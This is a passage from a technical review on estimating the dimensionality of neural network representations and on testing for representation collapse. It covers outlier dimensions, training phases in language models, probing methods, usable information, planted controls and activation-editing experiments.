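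It is still uncertain whether those conditions cause the failure by lowering rank. Testing this requires raising only the rank while keeping the harmful condition in place. The penalty Kumar and colleagues used comes closest, because their agents still learned from their own estimates. But a penalty on singular values can also change the size of the activations and the course of training, and either change could explain the better scores.

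## Measurements on trained language models

Most dimensionality estimates for language models come from finished models or saved checkpoints. The researcher chooses the inputs, the token positions and the layer, and these choices can affect the estimate more than differences between models do. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports a participation ratio of about 2 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 neurons per layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports 98 to 107 for networks of almost the same design.

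### Outlier dimensions in real models

Very low readings like the first often come from *outlier dimensions*, single coordinates whose variance is many times the average. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel studied how such coordinates affect cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two activation vectors are. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so a coordinate with very large values contributes most of it. In the language models they tested, just one to three coordinates could dominate the result. These weren't the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behaviour, and standardising the activations revealed similarities that the large values had hidden.

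Rudman and colleagues objected to judging how evenly a model uses its space by the average cosine over random pairs of vectors, as many papers had done. That average largely reflects the mean vector. If 768 coordinates are independent with mean zero and unit variance, adding a constant 100 to one of them raises the average cosine from 0 to about 0.93 but leaves the participation ratio at 768. In Parupudi's data on real models, random pairs have a higher average cosine in the text encoder multilingual-E5-large (0.71) than in the language model Qwen2.5-7B (0.57), yet the participation ratio is 11.6% of the number of dimensions in the first and only 0.2% in the second.

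In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff also argued that these coordinates can be useful. They fine-tuned language models on classification tasks and found that a single outlier dimension could be enough to classify the inputs with few errors. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a coordinate can distort comparisons between sentences in a pretrained model and still predict the label in a fine-tuned one. Deleting an outlier as noise without testing it could therefore remove information the task needs.

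Parupudi measured how much a dominant direction can hide by comparing 19 text encoders on seven sets of labeled sentence pairs, using 19 similarity measures that need no training. The score was the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels. In GPT-2, one coordinate held 41% of the variance. That alone would allow a participation ratio of up to 5.9, so a ratio of about 2 means the rest of the variance was concentrated too.

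GPT-2's sentence vectors contain useful information in directions with little variance, even though their ratio of 2 and the average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random pairs suggest that they barely distinguish sentences. The best alternative to cosine similarity raised the rank correlation on the same vectors by 0.148, or 59%. The successful measures compare the order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, which limits the influence of one huge value.

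In nine of the 19 encoders, including GPT-2, a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative to cosine similarity beat it by an average of 0.055 for these nine and 0.001 for the other ten. Model size, vector length and type of task did not explain the difference. When Parupudi removed the top ten principal directions from GPT-2's vectors, the advantage of the alternatives shrank from 0.148 to 0.016. With ten random directions removed instead, it was 0.21.

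Removing the top ten directions also raised cosine's correlation for the nine encoders from 0.324 to 0.417. That is still well below the 0.602 it reached for the other ten encoders, so the nine may also lack information the others have. For the other ten, the same removal lowered the correlation by 0.014, which suggests that their leading directions carried some useful signal.

An outlier can also dominate other kinds of rank. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted the best linear map from inputs to outputs for each feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, in three small language models. Whipp then found the smallest number of directions with which such a map could reach 90% of the full map's accuracy. Whipp calls this number effective rank, but it is a threshold rank and describes a map rather than a set of activations. It was 1 for GPT-2's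 third block and 376 for the first block of Pythia-160m, which has the same width and depth as GPT-2.

The full linear map explained 99.6% of the total output variance of GPT-2's block but only 16% of the variance of the median output neuron. One direction varied so much that the others hardly affected the total, so the rank of 1 doesn't mean that the block produces only one useful output.

Yet a small share of the variance can matter a great deal. The fourth block of llama-160m also has a very low rank, and the linear map explained 98% of its output variance. Replacing the block with that map raised the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average prediction loss, from about 41 to about 81, so the missing 2% evidently included something that later layers depended on.

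Outliers can also make a layer look harder to interpret than it is. Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent to imitate GPT-2's second feed-forward block, and after 3,000 steps it explained about 25% of the output variance. Solving the same least-squares problem exactly gave 95%. Gradient descent needed about 50,000 steps to catch up because the directions had such unequal scales, so a researcher who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that a linear layer approximates the block poorly.

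### Three phases of pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked dimensionality through the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two openly released families of language models. They ran the same 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's state at the last token. They call their main estimate RankMe, but they compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so it is the effective rank defined earlier. They also fitted a power law to the spectrum, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth.

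The effective rank dropped quickly at the start of training, while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell again in a "compression-seeking" phase. In OLMo-2 7B, further rises and falls followed. Li and colleagues describe the first drop as a collapse, meaning that variance became concentrated in the leading directions. The prediction loss was falling at the time, so the network was still distinguishing its inputs.

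The Pythia models' predictions were compared with a simple lookup, which finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the training text and counts which words followed it there. The models' agreement with the lookup rose during the entropy-seeking phase and peaked near its end. In the compression-seeking phase, agreement levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on the trivia questions of TriviaQA rose sharply. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Stopping training at the second fall in rank, on the assumption that it was damage, would have missed the improvement in trivia accuracy.

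Using the same texts, position and layer at every checkpoint rules out several explanations for the changes. The pattern also persisted when Li and colleagues varied the number of texts, their length, the dataset or the layer. But agreement with the lookup and accuracy on questions are properties of the models' outputs, so they don't show whether the last layer discarded any distinctions during the compression-seeking phase. Testing that would require training a readout in the same way on checkpoints from before and after the fall.

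Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained to sort inputs into classes. All three appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in any layer. The phases can therefore arise from training that is working normally.

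After pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers or on human preferences raised the rank and improved results on similar data, but made the models less robust on different data. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered the rank and increased rewards, but made outputs less varied.

### Eight runs of one architecture

To avoid the differences in data, size and training recipe between model families, Oskin trained one architecture, nearly identical to GPT-2 small, eight times on the same web text. Only the initial weights and the order of the data changed. Five runs converged and three did not, and Oskin separated them by prediction quality before calculating their legibility. The table also gives their accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

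| Run | Outcome | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Participation ratio, first five layers | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | converged | 19.00 | 26.7% | 103.0 | 34.6% |
| 2 | converged | 19.02 | 24.8% | 102.6 | 35.4% |
| 3 | converged | 19.09 | 27.4% | 106.7 | 33.6% |
| 4 | converged | 19.10 | 27.2% | 105.5 | 35.5% |
| 5 | converged | 19.65 | 25.8% | 98.4 | 38.4% |
| 6 | failed | 21.62 | 20.9% | 45.7 | 48.7% |
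| 7 | failed | 24.39 | 21.4% | 41.3 | 40.7% |
| 8 | failed | 39.51 | 15.2% | 30.3 | 49.2% |

The legibility score measures how well a feed-forward unit's weights predict what the unit responds to. Oskin used the weights to predict the eight tokens that drive each unit most strongly, then counted how many were in the actual top eight. Every failed run scored higher than every converged one.

Oskin's explanation is that a representation with less variety is easier to predict. If all tokens lay along a single line, a unit would respond most strongly to the tokens at one end, and its weights would only need to indicate which end. Many units would then indicate the same end. In another test, one nearly one-dimensional model scored 16.9 times the level expected by chance on a measure of how sharply units respond to particular tokens, but its 1,536 units had only nine different names. When Oskin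 accounted for the number of distinct names, the model scored below chance.

To compute the participation ratios in the table, Oskin inserted each candidate token at the same position in a set of different contexts, recorded the input to the layer's feed-forward block, and averaged it over the contexts. The ratios describe how these averaged vectors, rather than the raw activations, differ from token to token, so anything that depends on the context counts as noise.

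Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves some of that noise in the table. If σ² is the variance of a token's state across contexts and m is the number of contexts, then

measured covariance ≈ true covariance + (σ²/m)·I,

where I is the identity matrix. Like any noise spread over all directions, the extra term raises the participation ratio. Suppose 40 of 768 directions have a true variance of 1 and the others have none. Noise with a variance of 0.01 in each direction raises the ratio from 40 to about 56, while noise 700 times weaker leaves it at 40.

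This could have created a false difference between the runs, because σ² varied about 700-fold among them. Oskin points out that a better model's states usually change more with context, so noise would raise the ratio most in the best runs, which matches the direction of the observed gap.

To remove noise from the contexts, Oskin used a split-half estimate, with one table from each half of the contexts. The correction changed each run's ratio by less than one. The lowest ratio among converged runs and the highest among failed runs were 52.7 apart, so this noise can't explain the difference.

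The correction does not remove the bias from using a limited number of tokens, because both halves contain the same tokens. That bias lowers high ratios more than low ones, so it would make the gap between good and failed runs look smaller than it is. Under the law that Chun and colleagues derived, true ratios of about 129 and 43 would be measured as about 103 and 40 with 512 tokens, the number Oskin tested in another analysis.

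The failed runs that Oskin calls collapsed must still have carried some information about their tokens. In the second layer, two of them had participation ratios of only 2.2 and 1.1, whereas the converged runs never dropped below 75.8 in any layer. To predict the next word, a model needs information about the current one, which can reach the prediction only through the layer's states at the current position. If the second layer had erased that information, even the worst run's perplexity of 39.5 would be hard to explain. More likely, the tokens still differed by small amounts outside the one or two dominant directions, or in ways that averaging over contexts removed.

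The eight runs are good evidence that a low participation ratio can accompany failed training in this architecture. They don't show that low dimensionality caused the failure, since whatever disrupted training could also have lowered the ratio. The runs also show that an interpretability score can improve because a model has got worse, which is why Oskin reports model quality next to every legibility score.

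### A higher rank in a worse model

The opposite combination, a high rank and poor performance, occurs in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, an August 2026 preprint by Malik, Devan and Mehra from the company OneBit AI. They converted Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, so that each weight in its linear layers took one of only three values, then trained it on 72.4 million tokens to recover some of its lost ability. They then trained linear readouts on the final layer to pick the right answer to four-option MMLU exam questions.

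| Model | Effective rank | Readout accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 557.5 | 43.76% |
| Converted | 538.9 | 26.68% |
| Converted, then fine-tuned | 602.1 | 26.19% |

The headline figure in the last row, 108% of the original's effective rank, compares a fine-tuned model with an original that did not have the same fine-tuning. The conversion itself lowered the rank by 3%, and fine-tuning then raised it by 12%, in line with the rise Li and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on example answers. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the original model the same way before measuring its rank.

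Malik and colleagues conclude that the converted model has lost much of its specialist knowledge and isn't merely failing to express it. The readout only partly supports this. The original model answers 44.72% of the questions correctly, so for those questions its final layer has the answer ready for output. The converted model initially chose option A for 98.6% of questions, so its final layer may not indicate the right answer even if earlier layers contain the relevant facts. A nonlinear readout might also do better. Chance isn't exactly 25%, because the correct answers are unevenly spread over the four letters and always guessing the most common one would score slightly higher.

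The converted model did clearly worse on other tests. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, fell from 38.5% to 27.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3.1 times as high. Effective rank did not reflect this decline, whether the model had lost its knowledge or could no longer use it.

Malik and colleagues interpret the high rank as a sign that the model kept its capacity to learn. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the converted model reached 89.8% accuracy, or 95.6% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. But a task with two classes needs only one direction in the final layer, so this result barely tests whether the other several hundred are useful. The main results come from one conversion with one training budget, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect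 of cruder weights from that of too little training afterwards.

### Does repeated post-training cause collapse?

Developers often train a language model in several stages after pretraining, for example on instructions, then mathematics, then code, then refusals of unsafe requests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, claim that such a sequence can concentrate the representations and make the model slower to learn new tasks. By collapse they mean that representations become more concentrated or uniform, and they say the model need not lose all ability.

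The design in this May 2026 preprint is sensible. After each stage, the model processes the same 12,000 texts, with fixed wording, so differences in the inputs can't change the estimate. Each checkpoint then receives a small, fixed amount of training on a new task. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the effective rank fell from 74% of the layer's width to 58% over the four stages, and the score on the new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7.

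The two quantities have a correlation of 0.99 across the original model and the four stages. Both fell at every stage, so anything else that changed steadily, including the total amount of training, would correlate just as well. A short extra round of general instruction raised both again, to 64% and 65.2, but the extra training may have helped with the new task directly, without the higher rank contributing.

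The reporting has more serious gaps. The tables give no margins of error, although the core runs were designed to use three random seeds. The preprint doesn't name the training datasets. It describes a regression intended to separate the effect of rank from other measures but gives no coefficients, and its tables contain no results from the planned readout of each text's domain. It also states that the score on the current stage's task rose at every stage, but the table shows a fall from 67.5 after mathematics to 66.9 after code. Those scores come from different tasks, so they can't show a trend anyway.

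Liu and colleagues' effective rank for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74% of the layer width of 1,536 neurons, is also difficult to reconcile with Parupudi's measurements. An effective rank that high is possible only if the top direction holds at most about 8% of the variance. Parupudi found 14% in a single coordinate of the same model, and the top direction always holds at least as much as any one coordinate. Both figures could be correct, because Liu and colleagues used many tokens from each text and Parupudi used only the last. But Liu and colleagues don't explain why the outlier coordinate would have so little effect on their estimate.

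Findings on fine-tuning also conflict. Liu and colleagues found that general instruction training lowered the effective rank in the sequence they studied, whereas Li and colleagues and Malik and colleagues saw it rise after fine-tuning. Differences in layer, position or training method might explain this. The link between falling rank and slower learning after repeated post-training is best treated as a hypothesis until someone repeats the experiment with full reporting.

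### Matching inputs, positions, layers and seeds

The two estimates for GPT-2-sized networks, about 2 and about 100, come from different weights and from measurements that differ in almost every other respect. Parupudi averaged the token states within each sentence and compared sentences. Oskin averaged each token's state over contexts and compared tokens, using the inputs to the feed-forward blocks in the first five layers. The difference between the estimates is therefore not evidence that one network has a richer representation than the other.

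Token position affects dimensionality estimates because some tokens have far larger activations than others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun and colleagues found single coordinates with values in the thousands, often at the first token. Suppose a layer has 768 independent coordinates of unit variance, but one of them is 1,000 higher at the first token of every text. The participation ratio is 768 without the first token, but including it lowers the ratio to about 1.2 for texts of 128 tokens and about 6.6 for texts of 2,048 tokens. Averaging the tokens of each sentence doesn't solve the problem, because the first token counts for more in short sentences, so some of the variance reflects sentence length.

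Matching positions across model families is harder because they split the same text into different tokens. Models that share an origin are easier to compare. Three of Parupudi's encoders have the Mistral-7B architecture and use the last token's state. As a share of the number of dimensions, the participation ratio was 0.4% in the base model, 0.8% in E5-Mistral and 2.8% in SFR-Embedding-Mistral. The last two are versions trained to compare texts. Further training is the most likely cause of these differences, although the comparison can't show which part of it was responsible.

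The choice of inputs can change a measurement even when the text comes from one source. For GPT-2's eleventh block, Whipp's linear map explained 67% of the output variance in the main survey, 74% in a run with more tokens, and 43% on average when he fitted and tested it on different sections of the text. The pattern across all blocks was similar for encyclopedia articles, a novel and a book of puzzles. He did not repeat the rank measurements on the other texts, so it is unknown how stable they are.

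Dimensionality estimates should be compared layer by layer, because an average can hide an extreme value. The failed runs in Oskin's table had average ratios of 30 to 46 over five layers, but two of them had ratios close to 1 in the second layer. When models differ in depth, their layers don't correspond exactly, so comparing the whole curve of estimates across layers is more informative than comparing a single pair of layers.

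Repeated runs with the same recipe show how much a dimensionality estimate varies by chance. Oskin's five converged runs shared a recipe, and their participation ratios had a mean of 103 and a standard deviation of 3.2. If someone trained one network with each of two recipes, a difference of six or seven could easily be chance. The gap between Oskin's converged and failed runs is far too large to be chance. The 3% drop in effective rank after the ternary conversion is much harder to interpret because it comes from a single conversion.

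## Decoding tests, planted controls and interventions

Showing that a layer has lost information is harder than showing that it has kept some, because a readout may fail even when the information is still there.

### What a readout's error can show

Call the variable C, the network's input X and the layer's activations Z. A readout q looks at Z and gives a probability to each possible value of C. Its log-loss is the average of −log q for the value that turns out to be correct. Santoso and colleagues prove that

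average log-loss = H(C|X) + I(C; X|Z) + average KL(p‖q).

The terms are the input ambiguity, representation loss and readout mismatch from the three-bit example. Representation loss is the information about C that the input adds once the activations are known. Readout mismatch measures how far the readout's probabilities q are from p, the correct probabilities given the activations.

A readout with the correct probabilities has a log-loss of H(C|Z), and any other readout's log-loss is higher by the mismatch between its probabilities and the correct ones. The network computes Z from X, so H(C|Z) can't be lower than H(C|X), and the difference between them is the representation loss. The mismatch consists of the error of the best readout in the chosen class, such as the best linear one, and the additional error from imperfect fitting, for example with too few labelled examples.

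None of these quantities can be negative, so the log-loss is an upper limit on the representation loss. If C is a fair bit and a readout averages 0.1 bits of log-loss on new inputs, the layer has lost at most about a tenth of the bit, apart from sampling error. A high log-loss doesn't show that the layer has lost information. For the third bit in the noiseless three-bit example, the best logistic regression has a log-loss of 1.000 bits on encoding B, which has lost the whole bit, and 0.965 bits on encoding D, which has lost none of it.

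Training a readout on the input itself tests whether the input is ambiguous. Vakalis built images from a few known coordinates, and a linear readout recovered those coordinates from the images with an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.85. Ambiguity in the images therefore couldn't explain a much lower score from a trained model's state.

A successful readout shows only that the representation carries the variable being predicted. Santoso and colleagues show that a linear readout with K classes depends on at most K − 1 directions. A yes/no readout of 768 neurons would therefore give the same answers if the other 767 directions disappeared. Testing a detailed variable is better than testing a coarse one. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations carry the same information about a variable,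 they also carry the same information about anything computed from it. If a changed layer matches the original on the exact word, it also matches on the word's part of speech, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### Information that a given readout can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class V of permitted readouts:

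usable information = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z).

Here H_V(C|Z) is the lowest log-loss that any readout in V can reach with the activations, and H_V(C) is the lowest without them. The difference, H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z), equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible readout, and R² multiplied by the variance of C if V contains linear readouts that predict the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance.

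For the third bit, the information usable by logistic regression is 1 bit in encoding A, 0 in B and 0.035 bits in D. A later layer that converted D into A would raise this figure from 0.035 to 1 without adding information. Mutual information can't rise in this way. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise says that features can make existing information easier to use but can't create any. A linear readout's score can therefore rise or fall between two layers even if both carry the same information.

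An encrypted message is the extreme case. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it carries as much information about a label as the plain text does, but it carries almost none for a reader who can't break the cipher. Xu and colleagues use this example to motivate their definition, and it also shows that failed readouts, however many, can't prove that information is gone.

Enlarging the class of readouts never raises the best achievable log-loss, but it makes the readout harder to fit. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound is looser for more complex classes. In typical cases it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. A nonlinear probe that scores worse than a linear one on new inputs is probably overfitting.

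### A ladder of readouts

One failed readout is weak evidence, so it makes sense to try several. The first four in this table are ordered from least to most flexible.

| Readout | What success implies |
|---|---|
| Old probe, unchanged | The variable is present in roughly the same form as before |
| Old probe after an affine map | The variable is present, but the layer has rotated, stretched or shifted |
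| New linear probe with a tuned penalty | The variable is present along some direction, perhaps at a small scale |
| Nonlinear probe | The variable is present but may be entangled with others |
| Sparse decoder | The variable is present, possibly in superposition |

The old probe was trained on activations from an earlier checkpoint or a healthy copy of the network. If it fails on the changed network, the next step is to run the same inputs through both networks and fit the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that best predicts the healthy activations from the changed ones. Fitting the map requires no labels. The old probe is then applied to the predicted activations.

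The map has to run from the changed layer to the healthy one. In the three-bit example, a map from A to B only has to drop the third bit, so it works perfectly even though B has lost information. No map can recover A from B. Almudévar and Ortega quantify this asymmetry by comparing the old readout's log-loss on the mapped activations with its log-loss on the healthy layer. If the loss is higher even with the best permitted map, the increase is the usable information that the healthy layer adds to the changed one, for that readout and that class of maps.

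An affine map followed by a linear probe is also a linear probe, so a new linear probe trained on enough labels should do at least as well as that combination. A strong penalty on large weights can prevent this if the variable is stored at a small scale, as the ridge analysis showed. The penalty should therefore be tuned for each layer on data kept apart from the final test.

If the linear probe fails, a small neural network can detect information that is encoded nonlinearly, such as in products of activations. Plotting the network's score against the number of training examples helps distinguish a poor fit from missing information. If the score is still rising, the network needs more data. A sparse decoder, such as basis pursuit, is worth trying when superposition is likely.

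### Drift and apparent loss in one study

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes one failure that an affine map could repair and another in which new probes failed too. The main experiments used transformers with eight layers of 256 neurons, trained on 120,000 short stories. Each story filled a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The probes read the fourth layer between the third and fourth items. The models process text from left to right, so the activations there could not contain the last two items. Any probe that seemed to find them would have exposed a fault in the test.

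In the first case, Dingeto continued training the models and kept the old probes. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance in all three networks. Probes trained on one network also recovered nothing from a network trained from a different random seed, in all six pairs. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes' original accuracy in all nine cases. Without this step, the networks would have seemed to have lost the information about the stories' contents.

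Dingeto examined three of the nine maps more closely. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Changes confined to one or four directions recovered almost none, while changes that also stretched the space along 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it. A test limited to rotations would therefore have suggested that the networks had lost half of what the probes could previously decode.

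In the second case, the models trained with an extra objective that pulled their activations towards an incomplete reconstruction of those activations. At every strength of the objective tested, the stories' contents could no longer be decoded from the activations, although the models predicted text as well as before. New probes also failed, and Dingeto concludes that the information itself was gone.

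That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Dingeto reports new linear probes but no nonlinear ones. The objective reduces variation that the reconstruction misses, but it could leave a small remainder, as in encoding C. Since their predictions were unchanged, the models either kept everything their task required or got it by another route, such as attention to earlier words.

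In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with extra linear readouts that rewarded it for keeping 64 common words from the preceding text readable in its sixth layer. New probes then reached an AUC (the chance that a probe scores a text with the word higher than one without it) of 0.98–0.99. Dingeto then removed the readouts and kept training. The AUC fell to 0.83–0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79–0.81 after 2,000 steps. A copy that had never had the readouts scored 0.77–0.79.

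Dingeto trained new probes at every checkpoint, so outdated probes can't explain this fall. But the fall only returned the model to about the level of an ordinary language model, so poor linear readability is not in itself a sign of damage.

### Baselines for a successful probe

A probe's score means little without the score it would get by ignoring the activations. When Dingeto extended the Pythia experiment to 512 words, one version of the extra readouts reached a low training loss, but a new probe could not read the words at all. Most of the words were absent from most texts, so the extra readouts could do well by always predicting "absent". Giving more weight to the cases where a word was present solved the problem.

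The format of the answer can also raise a probe's score. Billa trained networks to compare two numbers and write LESS, EQUAL or GREATER one letter at a time. Just before the networks could do this reliably, when their accuracy was at or below 49%, linear probes predicted 94% to 97% of the next letters. If the probes could see the earlier letters of each correct answer, only the first letter required knowledge of the numbers. Guessing that letter and completing the word would then get about 91% of the letters right for two-digit numbers.

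Shuffling the pairing between activations and labels is the usual way to measure chance, but the new pairs can still be related. Dingeto first shifted the activations by one row and got a score of 0.163, well above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document and shared the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score down to chance.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds a property in the layer or learns it from the labels. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Common part-of-speech probes could memorise the labels well, so their high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence that the layer organised words by part of speech.

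A high score on such a control task is evidence against collapse, because a probe can predict a word's random label in new sentences only if the layer still distinguishes that word from others. This is true even if the layer doesn't represent parts of speech in any special way.

An untrained network provides another baseline. Random weights usually preserve the differences between inputs, so probes can do well on untrained networks, as Billa noted for the comparison task. If a trained layer beats the untrained one, training has made the variable easier to read. If it does worse with the same readout and the same amount of data, training has either removed information or made it harder to reach. This comparison requires training a new probe on the untrained network, because the old probe was never fitted to it.

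By the same reasoning, a strong probe is a good test of whether a layer has lost information, despite the common objection that the probe may compute the answer itself. It is not a good test of whether the network has finished a calculation. Suppose a layer stores two digits separately and a nonlinear probe reads their sum. The probe has done the addition, so its success doesn't show that the network can add. But the probe could not have found the sum if the layer had lost the digits.

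For the second question, one can compare a probe given both the input and the activations with a probe of the same kind given only the input. The first probe's improvement over the second is a conditional form of usable information, which *Data Checklist* describes as a way to factor out what is already known. It measures what the layer has made easier to read, beyond what such a probe could extract from the input alone.

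### Direct evidence of loss

For a stated noise level, one test can put an upper bound on how well any readout can perform, including readouts nobody has tried. The test needs pairs of inputs that differ in the variable of interest and as little else as possible, such as two versions of a story with different names. Both members of each pair should be equally likely.

Let δ be the distance between the two activation vectors, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every neuron. Even a readout that knew which pair it was looking at could pick the right member with a probability of at most

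Φ(δ/2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two vectors are a tenth of a noise standard deviation apart in every pair, no readout of any size can get more than 52% right. If they are four standard deviations apart, the limit is 97.7%, and the test gives no sign of loss.

As with capacity, the result depends on the noise level chosen. It also applies only to the layer and positions measured. Two stories may have nearly identical activations at the last word but very different ones at the name, and a transformer's later layers can use the activations at both positions.

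### Planted controls

Before applying these tests to a suspect network, one should check them on a healthy one by making changes with known effects. The simple layer below has 100 neurons, each storing its own fair bit as −1 or +1. The aim is to read the third bit. The old probe has weight 1 on the third neuron and stray weights of 0.01 on the others. The last two columns give the usable information about the third bit, assuming unlimited data, well-tuned probes and no noise except in the last row.

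| Planted change | Participation ratio | Accuracy of old probe | Bits usable by new linear probe | Bits usable by nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the third bit | 99 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Shrink it to 1/100 | 99.0002 | about 54% | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate all axes at random, then stretch one direction 100-fold | 1.02 | about 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Replace it with its product with the second bit | 100 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
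| Pack the first three bits on one axis with unit variance | 98 | 50% | 0.035 | 1 |
| Add noise of standard deviation 3 to every neuron | 100 | about 63% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The largest drop in participation ratio comes from a change that loses no information. The added noise destroys 92% of the bit but leaves the ratio at 100. Effective rank and RankMe stay within 0.1 of the participation ratio in every row except the stretched one, which has the same spectrum as the earlier stretched example. TwoNN would help little here because its error in high dimensions is far larger than a change of one or two dimensions.

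An affine map would restore the old probe after either the shrinking or the rotation and stretch, but not after the multiplication or the packing. The old probe fails after the shrinking because its stray weights, which were harmless before, now together contribute about ten times as much as the signal. The new probe can set these weights to zero.

A particularly useful control replaces the third bit with the product of the second and third. The product is a fair bit, uncorrelated with all the others, so the covariance matrix is unchanged. Logistic regression can then predict the original third bit no better than a constant guess, but a small neural network can learn to recover it by multiplying the product by the second bit. If the chosen nonlinear probe can't do this with the available data, its failure on a suspect layer is very weak evidence of collapse.

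Testing a sparse decoder requires a separate control in which many features share a smaller number of dimensions and only a few are active at a time. The table doesn't test one because all its bits vary on every input.

A trained network may spread a variable over many directions, so deleting one probe's direction can leave copies behind. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) describes an edit that gives every class the same average activation, after which no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Nonlinear information may survive, but one can remove that too by changing the input so that the network reads the same name in every story. If a probe still predicts the original names better than chance, the information must come from a leak or from clues elsewhere in the text.

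Vakalis shows how controls strengthen a negative result. Her model received a sequence governed by a hidden coefficient that couldn't be determined from any single frame but could be calculated from products of successive frames. A readout of those products recovered it with an R² of 0.81, while linear and nonlinear probes of the model's state scored within about 0.02 of zero. Other probes of the same states recovered known quantities with an R² of 0.85 to 1.0, so the activations and the probing procedure weren't broken.

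Vakalis then added a training objective that required the model to predict the coefficient. With the same architecture, data and number of steps, a probe of the state reached an R² of 0.78 in one run. In another run the model memorised its training examples, and it generalised only when the new objective had ten times the weight. These results make it likely that the original models had never stored the coefficient. She estimates that storing it would have improved their prediction loss by only about 0.3%, so training did little to favour it. She still counts the original result only as a decode null.

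### Editing what the probe finds

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. To test whether it does, one can change the information inside the layer and see whether the output changes to match. For example, one can replace the part of an activation vector that encodes the name Mia with the corresponding part from a story about Tom. If the network then continues the story with Tom, later layers use that part of the vector to get the name. As a control, an equally large change in a random direction shows how much the output changes from disruption alone.

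The edit has to follow the direction in which the layer stores the variable, which may differ from the probe's weights. Suppose one neuron holds a signal plus interference, s + n, and another holds only the interference, n. A linear probe with weights 1 and −1 recovers s exactly. But increasing s changes only the first neuron, while moving the activations along the probe's weights would also change the second, and so change n. Haufe and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain recordings in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. Regressing the activations on the variable gives the direction to edit along.

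Successful edits are strong evidence that the information is present and in use, provided the edited activations resemble ones the network normally produces. Failed edits are more ambiguous, because information can be present even where the model barely relies on it. This happened in Dingeto's work, where the content that training had made readable had almost no effect on behaviour, and transplanting the activations changed the output measure by only about 0.003.

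A network may also carry two copies of a variable, so that removing one makes no difference. Vakalis tested models that could learn a parameter either from single frames or from changes over time. She swapped one source at a time between sequences, and added a placebo swap that should have had no effect. The models relied on single frames for the parameter in both main settings, even where losing the temporal source would have raised the training loss more. When she removed the single-frame source during training, a probe recovered the parameter from the temporal source with an R² of 0.90. So how much a source could contribute to the loss didn't show whether the model relied on it.

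A model's behaviour can sometimes reveal information that probes miss. In a second kind of model, linear probes did not recover the temporal source (R² was slightly below zero), yet that source still improved predictions by 0.014 to 0.015 nats per token. The model's later stages are also a readout, so this improvement shows that the information reached them.

A single network may also be unrepresentative. Vakalis trained 20 copies of a model close to the point where the temporal source becomes readable. The copies differed only in their random seeds, and nine of them passed her threshold.

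### Relearning

If a network has lost an ability, a short period of retraining may bring it back faster than training from scratch would. When the whole network can change, retraining supplies the missing information again, so fast recovery is only weak evidence that the information was there all along, although researchers sometimes take it as a sign of this. Vakalis's models learned the missing coefficient once the task required it, which showed that the input contained the coefficient but not that the models' earlier state did.

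Freezing the network up to and including the suspect layer gives a much better test. Only the later layers can then learn, so they act as a large nonlinear readout. If the ability returns on new inputs, the frozen layer must have kept the information that the ability requires. In a transformer, the frozen part has to cover every position and any connection that bypasses the layer, or the later layers could get the information elsewhere.

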